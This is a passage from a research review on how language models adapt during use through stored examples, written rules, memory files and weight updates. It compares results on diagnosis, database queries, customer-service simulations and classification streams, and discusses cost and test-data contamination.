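| Average of all seven | 49.6% | 79.1% | 78.9% |

The stored examples helped every model, but the rules made no difference on average. Many of the rules were too narrow, such as one about considering heart disease when a patient has chest pain, which does little for patients with other diagnoses. The rules worked better for writing database queries, where the same kinds of error recur in many questions. There they improved on examples alone in 18 of 21 comparisons.

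Rules from the same source can help one model and hurt another. Rules written by Scout lowered its own accuracy by 10 points but raised Maverick's by 13. On a question-answering task, Maverick's own rules lowered its accuracy from 62.7% to 50.6%, and Chang and colleagues suspect that the rules sometimes overrode correct answers.

In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), the model kept its lessons in text files, which it could choose to read before a new task. On a mixed series of 12 writing tasks, it scored an average of 0.78 with these files and feedback, and 0.52 without them. The averages cover only the final tasks of each type, and another language model provided both the feedback and the scores. The result is therefore encouraging for learning a judge's stated preferences, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work for classification.

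### One bit of feedback or a full correction

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) compared two kinds of feedback on the same tasks. A language model acted as a bank's customer service agent and had to take the right actions in 97 simulated cases. It attempted each case four times and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it saved what it had learned in a memory as a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

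With one-bit feedback, the model learned only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not what to do. With full corrections, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. These are the success rates over all four attempts:

| Feedback | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| One bit | 10.3% | not tested |
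| Full correction | 17.0% | 39.7% |

Without a memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the cases. It solved 5 of those at least once with one-bit feedback and 22 with corrections. However, after solving a case, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with one-bit feedback, compared with 65% with corrections. Tablan and colleagues also say that a rule general enough to be useful can fail in a situation that only looks similar.

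Because the cases were repeated, it is hard to tell whether the system learned or only stored answers. Tablan and colleagues point out that the simulated customer's wording varied and that the rules also helped a different model. But success in the first round was about the same as without a memory, even though the memory already held lessons from many other cases by the time the system reached the later ones. The experiment shows that the system can learn to handle a recurring case, but does not show that its lessons carry over to new ones. The researchers were also testing their own company's memory product.

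A new language model can use rules that an earlier model stored as text, whereas stored feature vectors can become useless when a new network replaces the old one. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it used the memory built by Claude Sonnet 5.

### Changing the weights during use

In dynamic evaluation, the older alternative, a language model takes gradient steps on text it has just read, which usually improves its predictions of the text that follows. Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, call the result "memory in weights" and note that this blurs the distinction from in-context learning, since both condition the model on earlier text. Test-time training is a broader term for methods that update a model's weights or other internal state during use.

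The benefit may be small for some newer models. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, found that dynamic evaluation improved predictions by less than 1% in models whose layers already adjust an internal state as they process text, but by 8% to 20% in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words. Saka also shortened documents to remove information needed for various tasks. Updating the weights on the full document recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the model had adapted to style and vocabulary without storing usable facts.

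Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond Perplexity* that better text prediction is not evidence of useful memory. Neighbouring passages share topics and vocabulary, so an update can improve predictions without storing any particular fact. An update can also double the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.002, which lowers the log loss by 0.69, while the model still gives a different answer.

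The experiment trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model for one gradient step each on a sentence containing an invented access code, with the update restricted to a small set of directions (LoRA). The correct answers became more probable in every case, but none of the models produced a correct code in 48 questions.

With stronger updates, the smallest model answered 35 of the 48 direct questions correctly, but its score on a test of whether unrelated behaviour stayed the same fell from 98% to 10%.

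Song and colleagues therefore want researchers to test claims about memory in the weights against an explicit memory that receives the same information and questions, and to report how much computation each uses. In their comparison, a simple text search let the smallest model answer all 48 questions, but the search failed every time in a harder test with reworded facts and misleading alternatives.

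For classification, Grassi (2026), in *OCRR*, compared stored corrections with gradient steps on a set of bank customers' requests. The classifiers started with 67 types of request, and the stream then introduced ten new ones. After every wrong prediction, each system received the correct label:

| Method | New types | Old types |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among similar stored examples | 88.7% | 95.4% |
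| Fixed classifier mixed with a memory, weight of ½ | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| Gradient steps on the last layer | 54.4% | 92.8% |
| Gradient steps throughout a language network (LoRA) | 77.1% | 10.8% |

The last result is an extreme case of forgetting, because the stream contained only new types of request and the LoRA method didn't replay old ones. The method was also a weak competitor, starting at 67.5% on the old types while a simple classifier on fixed features started at about 95%. Grassi, who designed the voting system, acknowledges that replay might reduce the forgetting.

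### Prompt length, cost and familiar test data

Every example in a prompt adds to the computation needed for each prediction. In the diagnosis test, GPT-3.5 processed about 640 tokens per patient without examples and 4,440 with them. Adding rules takes longer still because the system has to write them first. In one of Chang and colleagues' database tests, the average time per question was 1.8 seconds without examples, 5.3 with them and 9.3 with examples and rules. LLM-as-RNN also calls the model several times per step, so a synchronous update may be too slow for a fast stream.

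*Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams* (2026) reduces computation for tabular models by using the same examples until it detects drift, so the model can process them once and reuse the stored results. A system that retrieves different examples for each input adapts faster but can't save computation this way.

Prompts also have a maximum length. Wu and colleagues used four examples instead of 16 for two of their tasks to stay within one model's limit. A longer prompt isn't always better, either. In the hospital test, short summaries of each visit worked better than the full records.

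Finally, a language model may have seen the test data in training. Lu and colleagues also tested their method on share prices and news headlines from 2008 to 2024, much of which could be in the models' training data. So could the diagnosis dataset, which has been public since 2022. If a model has memorised some answers, its accuracy without examples will be too high, which hides part of the benefit of a memory. But similar examples in the prompt could help the model recall memorised answers, which would make the memory look more useful than it is. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the access codes used in their test.
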